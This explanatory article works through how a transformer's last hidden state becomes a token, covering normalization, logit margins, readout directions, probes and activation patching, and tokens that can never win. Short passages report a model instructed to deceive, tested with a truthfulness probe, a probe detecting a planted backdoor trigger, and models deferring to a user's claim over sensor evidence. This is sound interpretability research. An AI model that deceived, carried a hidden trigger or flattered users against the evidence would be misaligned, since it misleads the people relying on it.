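# Whether a transformer's answer is read out along a single direction

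## How a hidden state becomes a token

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, use this architecture. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". After billions of multiplications, the model has a single list of numbers. The last step is simply to multiply that list by a fixed table, which gives a score for each candidate. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, relies heavily on this step because the exact relation between an internal quantity and the output is known here.

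### Vectors and directions

A vector is a list of numbers. A vector with two entries, such as (3, 4), can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin to the point three squares right and four squares up. By Pythagoras' theorem, its length is 5. Its direction is the way the arrow points, regardless of length, so (6, 8) has the same direction and is twice as long.

The projection of an arrow on a direction measures how much of the arrow lies along that direction. It is the distance from the origin to the foot of a perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip onto the line through the origin in that direction. For example, the projection of (3, 4) on the horizontal axis is 3. In general, the projection is the dot product of the arrow with a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of (3, 4) with (0.6, 0.8),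 a vector of length 1 in the arrow's own direction, is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the arrow's full length. With (0.8, −0.6), it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Vectors whose dot product is zero are orthogonal, or at right angles, and moving the arrow along one of them leaves its projection on the other unchanged.

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can reach by combining a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. In two dimensions, only one line through the origin is at right angles to a given direction. For vectors with 4,000 entries, the subspace at right angles to a given direction has 3,999 dimensions, and a measurement along that direction would miss anything that lies there.

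### From the prompt to the last hidden state

A tokenizer, a program separate from the network, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 (2024) has about 256,000. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. Our prompt has five words, each typically one token, so the model starts with five vectors, one per position.

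A stack of layers then changes these vectors (GPT-3 has 96 of them). Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on every position separately. MLPs often do the work of recalling facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Both modules add their output to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it. If h₀ is the embedding and the model has L layers, then after the last one

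h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where each term stands for what that module in fact produced on this prompt. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state, h. The running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made popular. By their account it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one module adds stays in the sum unless a later module cancels it.

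The last position of our prompt holds the word "is", whose embedding carries no information about France. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which goes straight from the embedding to the scores. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". After "is", it would predict "a" or "the" whatever country the prompt named. In the full model, only attention modules can bring information about France to that position.

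They also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This argument ignores normalization, but it explains why researchers look for meaning in directions and seldom in single coordinates, which have no special standing.

### From the last hidden state to a token

Only the hidden state at the last position goes into the scores for the next token. Before scoring, the model rescales it, a step known as the final normalization. It comes in two common forms. The older one is LayerNorm:

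LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

Here μ is the average of the d numbers in h and σ is their standard deviation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gain g and the bias b are vectors that the model learns in training and that stay fixed afterwards. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version without the averaging step, and transformers commonly use it without the bias as well:

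RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

In their tests it matched LayerNorm's results and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. (Working code adds a tiny constant under the square root, to avoid division by zero.)

Ignoring the gain, both formulas give the vector a length of √d. For example, RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, to get roughly (0.85, 1.13), which has length √2 and the same direction as before. It turns (300, 400) into the same vector. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, d is 3,584, so every hidden state has a length of about 60 after this step, whatever its original length.

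LayerNorm also subtracts the average of h's entries. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains that this projects h onto the subspace orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), and that dividing by σ then rescales the result to length √d. For (3, 4), the average is 3.5 and the result is (−1, 1). In two dimensions, the only possible results are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), unless the two entries are equal and nothing is left to rescale. In thousands of dimensions, the subtraction still removes only one. The gain then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, which turns the sphere of possible results into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves.

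Interpretability papers often leave normalization out of their equations. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) justifies this by saying that normalization changes only a vector's magnitude, not its direction. That is true of RMSNorm without its gain. LayerNorm can change the direction because it subtracts the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and unequal gains can change it in either case. The gain and the subtraction are the same linear operations for every input, so one can multiply them into the next matrix. One can't do this with the division, because its size depends on the hidden state h, but it divides every entry by the same positive number.

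The next matrix is the unembedding, W_U. It has one row per vocabulary token, the token's readout row, and each row is as long as the hidden state. The dot product of a readout row with the normalized state is that token's score, or logit:

logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

Gemma 2's nine-billion-parameter version turns 3,584 numbers into some 256,000 logits, using a matrix with over 900 million entries. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 both reuse the embedding matrix for this step, while many other models learn a separate one. Elhage and colleagues warn that we should not expect the unembedding to undo the embedding, despite its name, because it scores possible next tokens, and the next token is rarely the same as the current one. BERT, an earlier Google model, has a small nonlinear network before its output matrix, as Dar and colleagues note, so the formula applies only to that network's output.

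A toy model shows the rest of the arithmetic. Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions and the vocabulary three tokens. The last hidden state is (3, 4), and RMSNorm with all gains at 1 makes it (0.85, 1.13). To turn logits into probabilities, the model applies the softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / (exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + …)

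| Token | Readout row | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 3) | 5.09 | 90% | 71% |
| Lyon | (2, 1) | 2.83 | 9% | 23% |
| located | (−1, 1) | 0.28 | 1% | 6% |

Greedy choice picks the token with the highest logit, here "Paris". It does not need the softmax, which never changes the order of the scores. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so this toy model would answer "Lyon" about once in eleven tries. Before the softmax, the program can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. At temperature 2 the probabilities move closer together, as the last column shows, and "Lyon" comes up nearly one time in four. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so it chooses each token from a new hidden state.

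### Decoding and intervention

Suppose we want to know whether the hidden state at "is", halfway up the stack, already has something to do with Paris. One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. A linear probe with two possible labels computes w · h + b and checks whether the result is above zero, so it also measures a projection on a direction, in this case one found by training the probe. Researchers might collect hidden states from a few thousand prompts about capitals, label each by continent, train the probe on half of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the label can be decoded from the hidden state.

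Even a probe's high accuracy should be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work in which probes recovered a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights. It also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the probe on randomized labels and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than complex ones, which can memorize their training data.

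The other approach is to change the hidden state and watch the output. We can remove the projection on a probe's direction w by replacing h with h − (h · w / |w|²) w. In the two-dimensional picture, this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) when w is horizontal. We can also swap hidden states between prompts, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. For example, we run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the hidden state at some layer, then run the French prompt and put all or part of the Italian state in the same place. If the model now answers "Rome", the part we swapped held something that the later layers use.

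A probe can decode information from a hidden state even when changing that state would not affect the output. In our prompt, a probe could very likely identify the country from the hidden state at the position of "France" after the last layer. But no attention module remains to carry information from there to the position of "is", so we could overwrite that vector with noise and the token after "is" would stay the same. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same pattern in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that show the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

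Within a single hidden state, the directions that a probe relies on partly overlap with those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truthfulness probe to Gemma 2 while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements "True" or "False". They split the hidden state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these directions by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. The top hundred directions in each ranking had twelve in common. Removing directions that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for directions that only the probe weighted heavily and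 1 percent for random ones.

Two details qualify this result. When the team ranked directions on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12 against 8.5 percent. When they chose directions by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active each direction was as well as how well it lined up with the probe, the flip rate rose to 17.6 percent. Part of the original result therefore came from judging the probe by its weights alone. The evidence is also limited to one preprint on one model. Still, it illustrates that a direction can matter a good deal to a probe while having little effect on the answer.

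Interventions can mislead too. If we remove a piece of information and the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. A removal that is too crude can also damage other information. And for some purposes, we don't need to show that the model uses the information. The same survey describes a linear probe on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden bad behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe scored prompts with the trigger above prompts without it more than 99 percent of the time. That may be enough for an alarm, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found.

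Every logit is a dot product with the same normalized vector, so the choice between two tokens depends on where the last hidden state lies along one direction, the readout direction. This arithmetic does not establish that the model's answer is stored only along that direction, that earlier layers already hold it there, or that pushing the state along it will change the answer as intended. Which of these claims do experiments support, and how well can we predict the model's output from a measurement on a hidden state?

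## Why a choice between two tokens depends on one direction

Suppose we only want to know whether a model prefers "Paris" or "Rome" as its next token. We could compute the two logits and compare them, but it is more useful to subtract one from the other. Leave the final normalization aside for a moment, and let h be the last hidden state and w_Paris and w_Rome the two readout rows. The difference between the logits, known as the margin or the logit difference, is

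margin = h · w_Paris − h · w_Rome = h · (w_Paris − w_Rome)

The last step factors out the hidden state, just as 7 × 5 − 7 × 3 becomes 7 × (5 − 3). If the margin is positive, "Paris" has the higher score, and if it is negative, "Rome" does. The hidden state may have thousands of entries, but they affect this comparison only through their dot product with one vector, which is the same for every prompt.

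Suppose a toy model has a three-dimensional hidden state, h = (2, 1, −1), and the readout rows w_Paris = (1, 0.5, 0) and w_Rome = (0.5, 1, 0). The logits are 2.5 for Paris and 2 for Rome, so the margin is 0.5. The difference between the rows is v = w_Paris − w_Rome = (0.5, −0.5, 0), and its dot product with h is also 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

We can split h into a part along v and a part orthogonal to v. The part along v is (h · v / |v|²) v. Here h · v and |v|² are both 0.5, so this part is v itself, and the remainder is (1.5, 1.5, −1). The remainder is far longer than v and accounts for most of both logits, but it adds 2.25 to each, so its contributions cancel when we subtract one logit from the other. The same is true of any vector orthogonal to v, however large, because if its dot product with w_Paris − w_Rome is zero, its dot products with w_Paris and w_Rome are equal.

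### The smallest edit that changes the choice

An edit to h makes the two tokens tie if it lowers the margin by 0.5. The shortest such edit removes the component of h along v, leaving (1.5, 1.5, −1), where both logits are 2.25. Its length is about 0.71. Lowering the first coordinate from 2 to 1 also produces a tie, but that edit has length 1, because part of it is perpendicular to v and doesn't change the margin. In general, the shortest edit that produces a tie has length |margin| / |v|, and going slightly further in the same direction changes the choice. At (1.4, 1.6, −1), for example, the margin is −0.1, so "Rome" has the higher logit.

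"Shortest" here refers to ordinary length in the model's own coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that applying an invertible matrix to all the readout rows and a compensating one to the hidden states leaves every dot product between a row and a hidden state unchanged. This change of coordinates preserves every margin but can change which edit is shortest. So the model's outputs determine where the ties are, but the size of the edit needed to reach one also depends on how we measure distance.

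### From the margin to probabilities

In the ratio of two probabilities, the total that the softmax divides by drops out:

P(Paris) / P(Rome) = exp(margin)

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence about John and Mary that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" one of 15.35, a margin of 2.74. "Mary" should therefore be about e^2.74, or 15.5, times as likely as "John". The printed probabilities are 70.07 and 4.54 percent, a ratio of 15.4, which agrees up to rounding.

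The margin gives the odds between two tokens, but not how likely either one is. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Shifting the margin between those two changes the prediction a lot, but the same shift between two tokens that the model would almost never produce barely changes it. A model can therefore have a large margin for "Paris" over "Rome" when it is about to write "located".

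### Adding the final normalization

With RMSNorm, we can multiply the gain g into the rows, so the logit of token k is

logit of k = w_k · (g ⊙ h) / RMS(h) = (g ⊙ w_k) · h / RMS(h)

Subtracting the logits of two tokens gives

margin = v · h / RMS(h), where v = g ⊙ (w_Paris − w_Rome)

This v, with the gain multiplied in, is the readout direction. RMS(h) is always positive, so dividing by it changes the size of the margin but not its sign. The smallest change to h that produces a tie is also the same as it would be without the division, because the margin is zero exactly when v · h is zero.

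In the toy model, with every gain equal to 1, RMS(h) is √2 and the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.354. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only two tokens, "Paris" would have a probability of about 0.59. Changing the third coordinate of h from −1 to −7 leaves v · h at 0.5, because the edit is orthogonal to v, but it raises RMS(h) to about 4.24. The margin then falls to 0.118, and the probability of "Paris" to about 0.53. As the third coordinate grows in magnitude, this probability approaches one half but never reaches it. Greedy decoding would therefore still choose "Paris", but sampling would produce "Rome" more often than before. An orthogonal edit can change how often the model gives each answer, but not which answer is more likely. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that adjust a model's confidence in this way.

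Leaving the gain out can give the wrong answer. Suppose the gains are (1, 3, 1). The readout direction becomes (0.5, −1.5, 0) and its dot product with h is −0.5, so "Rome" scores higher. Using the plain difference between the rows would have given "Paris". Skipping normalization can still be accurate enough for finding the top tokens. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) takes the difference between the hidden states of two matched prompts and multiplies it by the unembedding, without applying the final LayerNorm. The top five tokens were the same as in the normalized version, and the two sets of scores had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 would mean the same direction. But a small error is more likely to change a choice between two closely matched tokens than a list of top tokens.

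With LayerNorm, we can move the subtraction of the average into the direction as well, by subtracting from v the average of its own entries:

margin = (v − v̄) · h / σ, again leaving out any bias

Here v̄ is that average, subtracted from every entry, and σ is the standard deviation of h's entries. With the gains (1, 3, 1), the centred direction is about (0.83, −1.17, 0.33), and its dot product with h is 0.17. The model now gives "Paris" the higher score again, with the same hidden state and rows that gave "Rome" under RMSNorm. The third coordinate now also affects the choice, although both rows have a zero there, because raising it raises the average of h's entries, which LayerNorm subtracts from the other two coordinates. Researchers who want to test an edit "orthogonal to the readout direction" in a LayerNorm model therefore need the centred direction.

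A TransformerLens notebook checks this calculation on eight prompts like the one about John and Mary. GPT-2 small's logits favored the right name by 3.552 on average. The notebook then takes the last hidden states, applies the LayerNorm scale, and projects them on the differences between the rows, with the gain multiplied in. It also centers the weights that write to the residual stream, which has the same effect as centering the direction. The average is again 3.552. The calculation is exact, so any discrepancy beyond rounding would have meant a mistake in the code.

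Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, used the direction to change answers. They gave four language models sensor data that supported one answer, such as walking, and a user's claim that supported another, such as sitting. The models often followed the user. The researchers then subtracted the row for the claimed answer from the row for the sensor-supported one and multiplied the difference by the gain. They removed the component along the hidden state, since moving along it changes only the state's length, and pushed the hidden state in the direction that remained. This flipped 80.2 percent of 802 wrong decisions, while pushes of the same size in random directions flipped none.

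The contrast is less surprising than it looks because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. A random push therefore moves the margin only one or two percent as far as a well-aimed push of the same size. The result confirms that the direction matters for the output, as the formula requires, but it doesn't show that the models compared the sensor data with the user's claim along that direction while computing the answer.

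Some models also apply a softcap, a function that squeezes large logits toward a ceiling. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excludes two Gemma 4 models from one comparison because they do this. With a softcap, the margin is no longer proportional to v · h, even for a fixed scale. But the same increasing function acts on every logit, so the softcap doesn't change which token is ahead.

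### When the model has a bias

The argument about the sign relied on the whole margin being divided by the scale. That fails if the model adds something after the division. LayerNorm can have a bias b, and some models add a separate constant c to each token's logit, called an output bias. The margin then becomes

margin = v · h / scale + β, where β = (w_Paris − w_Rome) · b + c_Paris − c_Rome

with v in its centred form if the model uses LayerNorm. The term β is the same for every prompt, and a longer hidden state does not shrink it.

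In the toy model with RMSNorm and unit gain, adding an output bias lets an edit orthogonal to v change the choice. If the bias favors "Rome" by 0.2, the margin at h = (2, 1, −1) is 0.354 − 0.2 = 0.154, so "Paris" still wins. Changing the third coordinate to −7 is an edit orthogonal to v, and it lowers the margin to 0.118 − 0.2 = −0.082, so "Rome" wins. The choice switches when the third coordinate passes about −3.7, where the scale reaches 2.5 and 0.5 / 2.5 equals the bias.

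If we take the measurement after the division, the threshold is fixed, and "Paris" wins whenever v · h / scale is greater than −β. One direction still decides the choice, but the hidden state has to be rescaled first, and the cutoff is no longer zero.

GPT-2 has a LayerNorm bias and no output bias, and BERT has both. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that the LayerNorm bias pushes both models toward common words. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 stretches of text and compared the average with the word frequencies in its training data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For GPT-2 small, removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. For the two largest versions of GPT-2, it rose only to 0.17. These averages don't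 measure how often the bias decides a particular choice, but they suggest that it matters much less in the larger models.

According to TransformerLens, GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm bias favors "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit. On the prompt where "Mary" is the right answer, the model's margin for "Mary" is 3.34, so the part that depends on the hidden state must be about 4.3. On the mirrored prompt, where "John" is right, the margin for "John" is 3.20, and the part that depends on the hidden state is about 2.2. The tutorial could ignore the bias because each pair of names appears in both orders, so the constant cancels in the average. Someone who projected a single hidden state and ignored the bias would be off by 1 logit, enough to pick the wrong name when the margin is small.

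In models with neither kind of bias, the cutoff is zero.

### Why the winner's own row is not enough

The row for "Paris" alone doesn't determine whether a model chooses "Paris" over another token, so the subtraction is necessary. Guda (2026) uses a single row for a different purpose in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, calling the row of the token that a model currently predicts its "prediction direction" and measuring how the hidden states of eighteen models vary around it. That row is a reasonable reference point for describing the geometry of the hidden states, but Guda notes that a token's lead also depends on its near-competitors.

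In the toy model with unit gain, adding (−0.5, 1, 0) to h gives (1.5, 2, −1). This edit is orthogonal to the row for "Paris", so the dot product with that row stays at 2.5. But the dot product with the row for "Rome" rises from 2 to 2.75, so the model's answer changes to "Rome". A researcher who monitored only the projection on the row for "Paris" would see no change. Moving h along the row for "Paris" also raises the dot product with the row for "Rome", because the two rows overlap. A step of a given length in that direction therefore raises the margin (before normalization) by less than a third as much as the same step along v.

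A more basic problem is that the model's behavior doesn't even determine what a single row is. If we added the same vector to every row of the unembedding, every logit would change by the same amount and every probability would stay the same, but the row for "Paris" could point almost anywhere. TransformerLens makes this kind of change when it loads GPT-2 small, centring the unembedding to simplify the analysis. The differences between rows stay the same. He et al. make the same point about the average row, which contributes to each token's score but cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. In their example, Qwen3.5-2B is given text about a programmer who "reproduced the crash and filed a", and the score for "bug" exceeds that for "insect" by 20.37, a difference to which whatever the two rows have in common adds nothing.

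The direction changes when the rival does. Suppose the toy model also has the token "Lyon", with the row (1, 0, 0.5). The direction that separates "Paris" from "Lyon" is (0, 0.5, −0.5), which makes an angle of 120 degrees with the one that separates "Paris" from "Rome". The third coordinate had no say in the sign of the margin over "Rome", but it affects the margin over "Lyon" directly. In GPT-2 small's sentence about the milk, the closest rival to "Mary" was not "John" at all but "the", with a logit of 15.38 against 15.35. The direction for "Mary" over "John" shows which name the model prefers, not whether it will write a name. (With more than two candidates, one has to keep track of several such directions at once.)

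Related pairs of tokens sometimes have nearly the same direction. *All or None* (2024) cites findings that the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest". If two such differences are exactly parallel and there is no bias, the margins of the two pairs are proportional for every hidden state. Whether the differences are parallel depends on the rows the model learned, and for other pairs they may not be. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) caution in *MetaSteer* that the margin formula alone gives no common direction across examples when the pair of tokens changes.

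They add that for answers of several tokens, the formula holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge. Suppose a model can answer "New York" or "New Delhi". Both begin with "New", so the model chooses between them at the next token, using the hidden state it computes after writing "New". If the answers continue past that token, their total probabilities also depend on later hidden states, and no single projection gives the ratio between them.

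### Four claims

It helps to have names for this arithmetic result and for the three stronger claims that people often draw from it.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Algebraic | At the last layer, the state's projection on one direction fixes the sign of the margin between two tokens (with the adjustment above if there is a bias) |
| Storage | What the model holds about its answer lies only along the readout direction |
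| Depth | Earlier layers carry the answer along the same direction as the last layer |
| Control | Moving the state along the readout direction changes what the model says, in the way intended |

Researchers have drawn similar distinctions before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, as "not one hypothesis but a family". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out three meanings that Park and colleagues distinguished in 2024. A direction can be a consistent difference between words (such as "queen" minus "king"), something we project onto to measure a feature, or something we add to a hidden state to turn one word into the other. The last two correspond roughly to reading an answer and controlling it.

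The algebraic claim follows from the way a transformer computes its logits, so it is as true of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about capitals, as of a trained one. It therefore can't establish where training has put information about the answer or which layers use that information. Both depend on the weights a model has learned, and small examples show that a claim about either can be false even though the algebraic claim holds.

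A model can keep a second copy of the answer outside v, the direction that determines the choice. Suppose our toy model has the last hidden state (2, 1, −1) after a prompt about France and (1, 2, 1) after one about Italy. The margins for "Paris" over "Rome" are 0.5 and −0.5 before normalization, so it answers both correctly. Removing the part of each state along v leaves (1.5, 1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1.5, 1), which makes both choices ties. But the third coordinate still differs, and a probe could recover the right answer for both prompts from its sign alone.

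The readout direction can miss the answer at an earlier layer. Suppose the two stripped-down states are the model's hidden states just before the last layer. The last layer multiplies v by minus the third coordinate and adds the result to the state. It adds (0.5, −0.5, 0) for the prompt about France and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for Italy, which produces exactly the final states above. Before that layer, the projection on the readout direction is zero for both prompts. A researcher who measured only that projection would conclude that the answer was not yet determined, although the third coordinate had already determined it. Something similar may happen in real models. Measurements in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) are consistent with the view that hidden states in earlier layers are hard to read with the final unembedding because each layer has its own coordinates.

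The control claim can fail for a related reason. Suppose the last layer first erases whatever its input contains along v, and then writes the answer from the third coordinate as before. Pushing the earlier state along v would not change the output, however large the push. Editing the state after the last layer avoids this problem, since no later module can undo the edit, but it can still produce an unintended answer. For example, adding (3, −3, 0) to the state (2, 1, −1) pushes it along v, toward "Paris" and away from "Rome", and gives (5, −2, −1). The margin over "Rome" rises from 0.5 to 3.5 before normalization, as expected, but "Lyon" now has the highest score of the three.

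Even when the edit produces the intended token, it determines only that token. If we push the hidden state toward "Rome" after "The capital of France is" and the model outputs "Rome", it computes the next hidden state from the sentence ending in "Rome", but we no longer edit that state. The model could then go on to correct itself.

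## Choices among more than two tokens

Many questions have more than two possible answers. A multiple-choice exam offers A, B, C and D, and a one-digit sum has ten candidate digits. Four options make six pairs, each with its own readout direction, but at most three of these directions are independent. To see why, take D as a reference and form the differences w_A − w_D, w_B − w_D and w_C − w_D, with the normalization's gain already multiplied into the rows. Any other difference follows by subtraction, for example

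w_A − w_B = (w_A − w_D) − (w_B − w_D)

K candidates have K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but the row difference for any pair can be built from the K − 1 differences from a common reference. The row differences therefore span a space of at most K − 1 dimensions, called the readout subspace. The ten digits have 45 pairs, but their readout subspace has at most nine dimensions. It has fewer if one of the differences from the reference is a linear combination of the others.

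In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) apply this count to models that classify a recording as one of four emotions. The three differences were independent in all the systems they analyzed. If such a model has 4,096 dimensions, changing the normalized state in the other 4,093 does not affect the gaps between the options' logits.

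This holds only for the comparison among the four options. A model that can write anything might begin with "The" instead of an option letter. So when Peng and Nuchged edit hidden states and let the model write freely, they switch to the four-dimensional span of the option rows themselves, which also determines each option's own logit. Whether an option gets a higher logit than "The" also depends on the row for "The", so strictly there are five candidates and up to four differences.

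### The region where a token wins

Zhang and colleagues note that, in their four-option sensor questions, "A" wins only if its margin over each of the other three options is positive. Each of these conditions restricts the hidden state to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and "A" wins when the state lies in all three. To win against Gemma 2's whole vocabulary, a token must meet about 256,000 such conditions.

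In the toy model with the tokens "Paris", "Lyon" and "located", the rows are (2, 3), (2, 1) and (−1, 1), so "Paris" beats "Lyon" when 2h₂ > 0 and beats "located" when 3h₁ + 2h₂ > 0. Both conditions hold in a wedge of about 124 degrees with its point at the origin. "Lyon" wins in a wedge of 90 degrees, and "located" in the remaining 146.

It may seem that we could find the winner by checking which row the state lies along most closely. We would scale every row to length 1, project the state on each, and take the largest result. This can fail even with three tokens. At h = (3, 1), before normalization, the numbers are:

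| Token | Row | Length of row | Logit | Projection on the normalized row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 3) | 3.61 | 9 | 2.50 |
| Lyon | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 7 | 3.13 |
| located | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | −2 | −1.41 |

The state is closer in direction to the row for "Lyon", but the row for "Paris" is long enough that "Paris" still gets the higher logit. The final normalization rescales the state, not the rows, so it doesn't change this result.

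*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) points out that, with a bias, some winning regions can be enclosed on all sides. The network's states might never reach such a region, even though it exists mathematically.

### Tokens that can never win

Some tokens have no winning region. Suppose we add "Lille" to the toy model with the row (0.5, 1.5). This row is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of 1/4 for "Paris", 1/4 for "Lyon" and 1/2 for "located". Each logit is the dot product of the token's row and the hidden state, so the logit of "Lille" is always the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so the logit of "Lille" is never higher than all the others.

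The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points, it is a triangle. Without a bias, a token can get the single highest logit if and only if its row lies outside the convex hull of the other rows. In that case, a flat boundary separates its row from the others, and a state perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the token's side, gives the token the highest logit.

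This argument also explains why one direction is not enough for three answers. Suppose all the row differences among the ten digits were parallel to a single vector u. The ten rows would then lie on a line. Whenever u · h was positive, the digit at one end would win, and whenever it was negative, the digit at the other end. The eight digits in between would never win. (A separate output bias for each token could change this by putting a middle digit ahead when u · h is close to zero.)

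Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model of width two or more can give the correct next token the highest probability, however large the vocabulary. In two dimensions, for example, the rows of the unembedding matrix could be arranged like the numerals on a clock face, so that a hidden state pointing at 7 has its largest dot product with the row for 7. But with 256,000 evenly spaced tokens, the top token's logit would exceed its neighbors' by less than a billionth of its value, so the rows would have to be extremely long for the model to give that token a noticeably higher probability than its neighbors.

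The rows a real model has learned determine whether it has unreachable tokens. To test a token, Grivas and colleagues started with a hidden state equal to that token's row. If another token scored highest there, they reflected the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again. When this search failed, they used linear programming, a slower method that either finds a state where the token scores highest or proves that none exists. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of 150 models. All 13 were translation models from one collection, and most of the affected tokens were rare fragments, such as "erecti". The seven language models they tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, had none.

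Newer models mostly look similar at full precision. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, found no unreachable tokens in Llama-3.2-1B or in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 1,401 rows may be unreachable. Only four of these are exact duplicates, and the rest are poorly trained rows clustered so closely that it is hard to tell whether they are reachable.

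Quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, can make the problem worse. If rounding makes two rows of the output matrix identical, their tokens always tie, so neither can have the highest score alone. When the output matrix was rounded to 8 bits, Llama-3.2-1B lost between 160 and 284 tokens, depending on the method, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost more than 800. With one method, Qwen lost 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens. However, for the three models that Pappalardo checked, none of the tokens lost at 8 bits was the correct next token at any of 32 million positions in Wikipedia text. The clearest harm came from rounding GPT-2 to 3 bits, which made rows for digits identical, but that model's predictions had already collapsed at 4 bits.

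These results apply to greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. Sampling can still produce a token that never has the highest logit, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. Even if a token has the highest logit in some region of hidden-state space, greedy decoding may never pick it in practice, because there may be no prompt that produces a hidden state in that region.

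### What a narrow hidden state does to probabilities

Limited width restricts a model's ranking of all its tokens much more than its top choice. In the plane, three tokens form three pairs, and the boundaries between them cut the plane into six wedges, one for each possible ranking. A fourth token brings the total to six boundaries and at most twelve wedges, but four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, so at least half the rankings are impossible. Grivas and colleagues explain that K tokens need K − 1 dimensions for every ranking to be possible, and a real model's vocabulary is many times larger than its width.

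Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) made a similar argument about probabilities in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Their argument uses a table with one row for every context and one column for every token, where each cell holds the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. A model of width d computes its own table of logits from d numbers per context, so that table has a rank of at most d. Adding a constant to all the logits in one context doesn't change the probabilities, and such constants can change the rank by at most one. Because of this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context if the true table has a rank above d + 1, whatever its layers compute.

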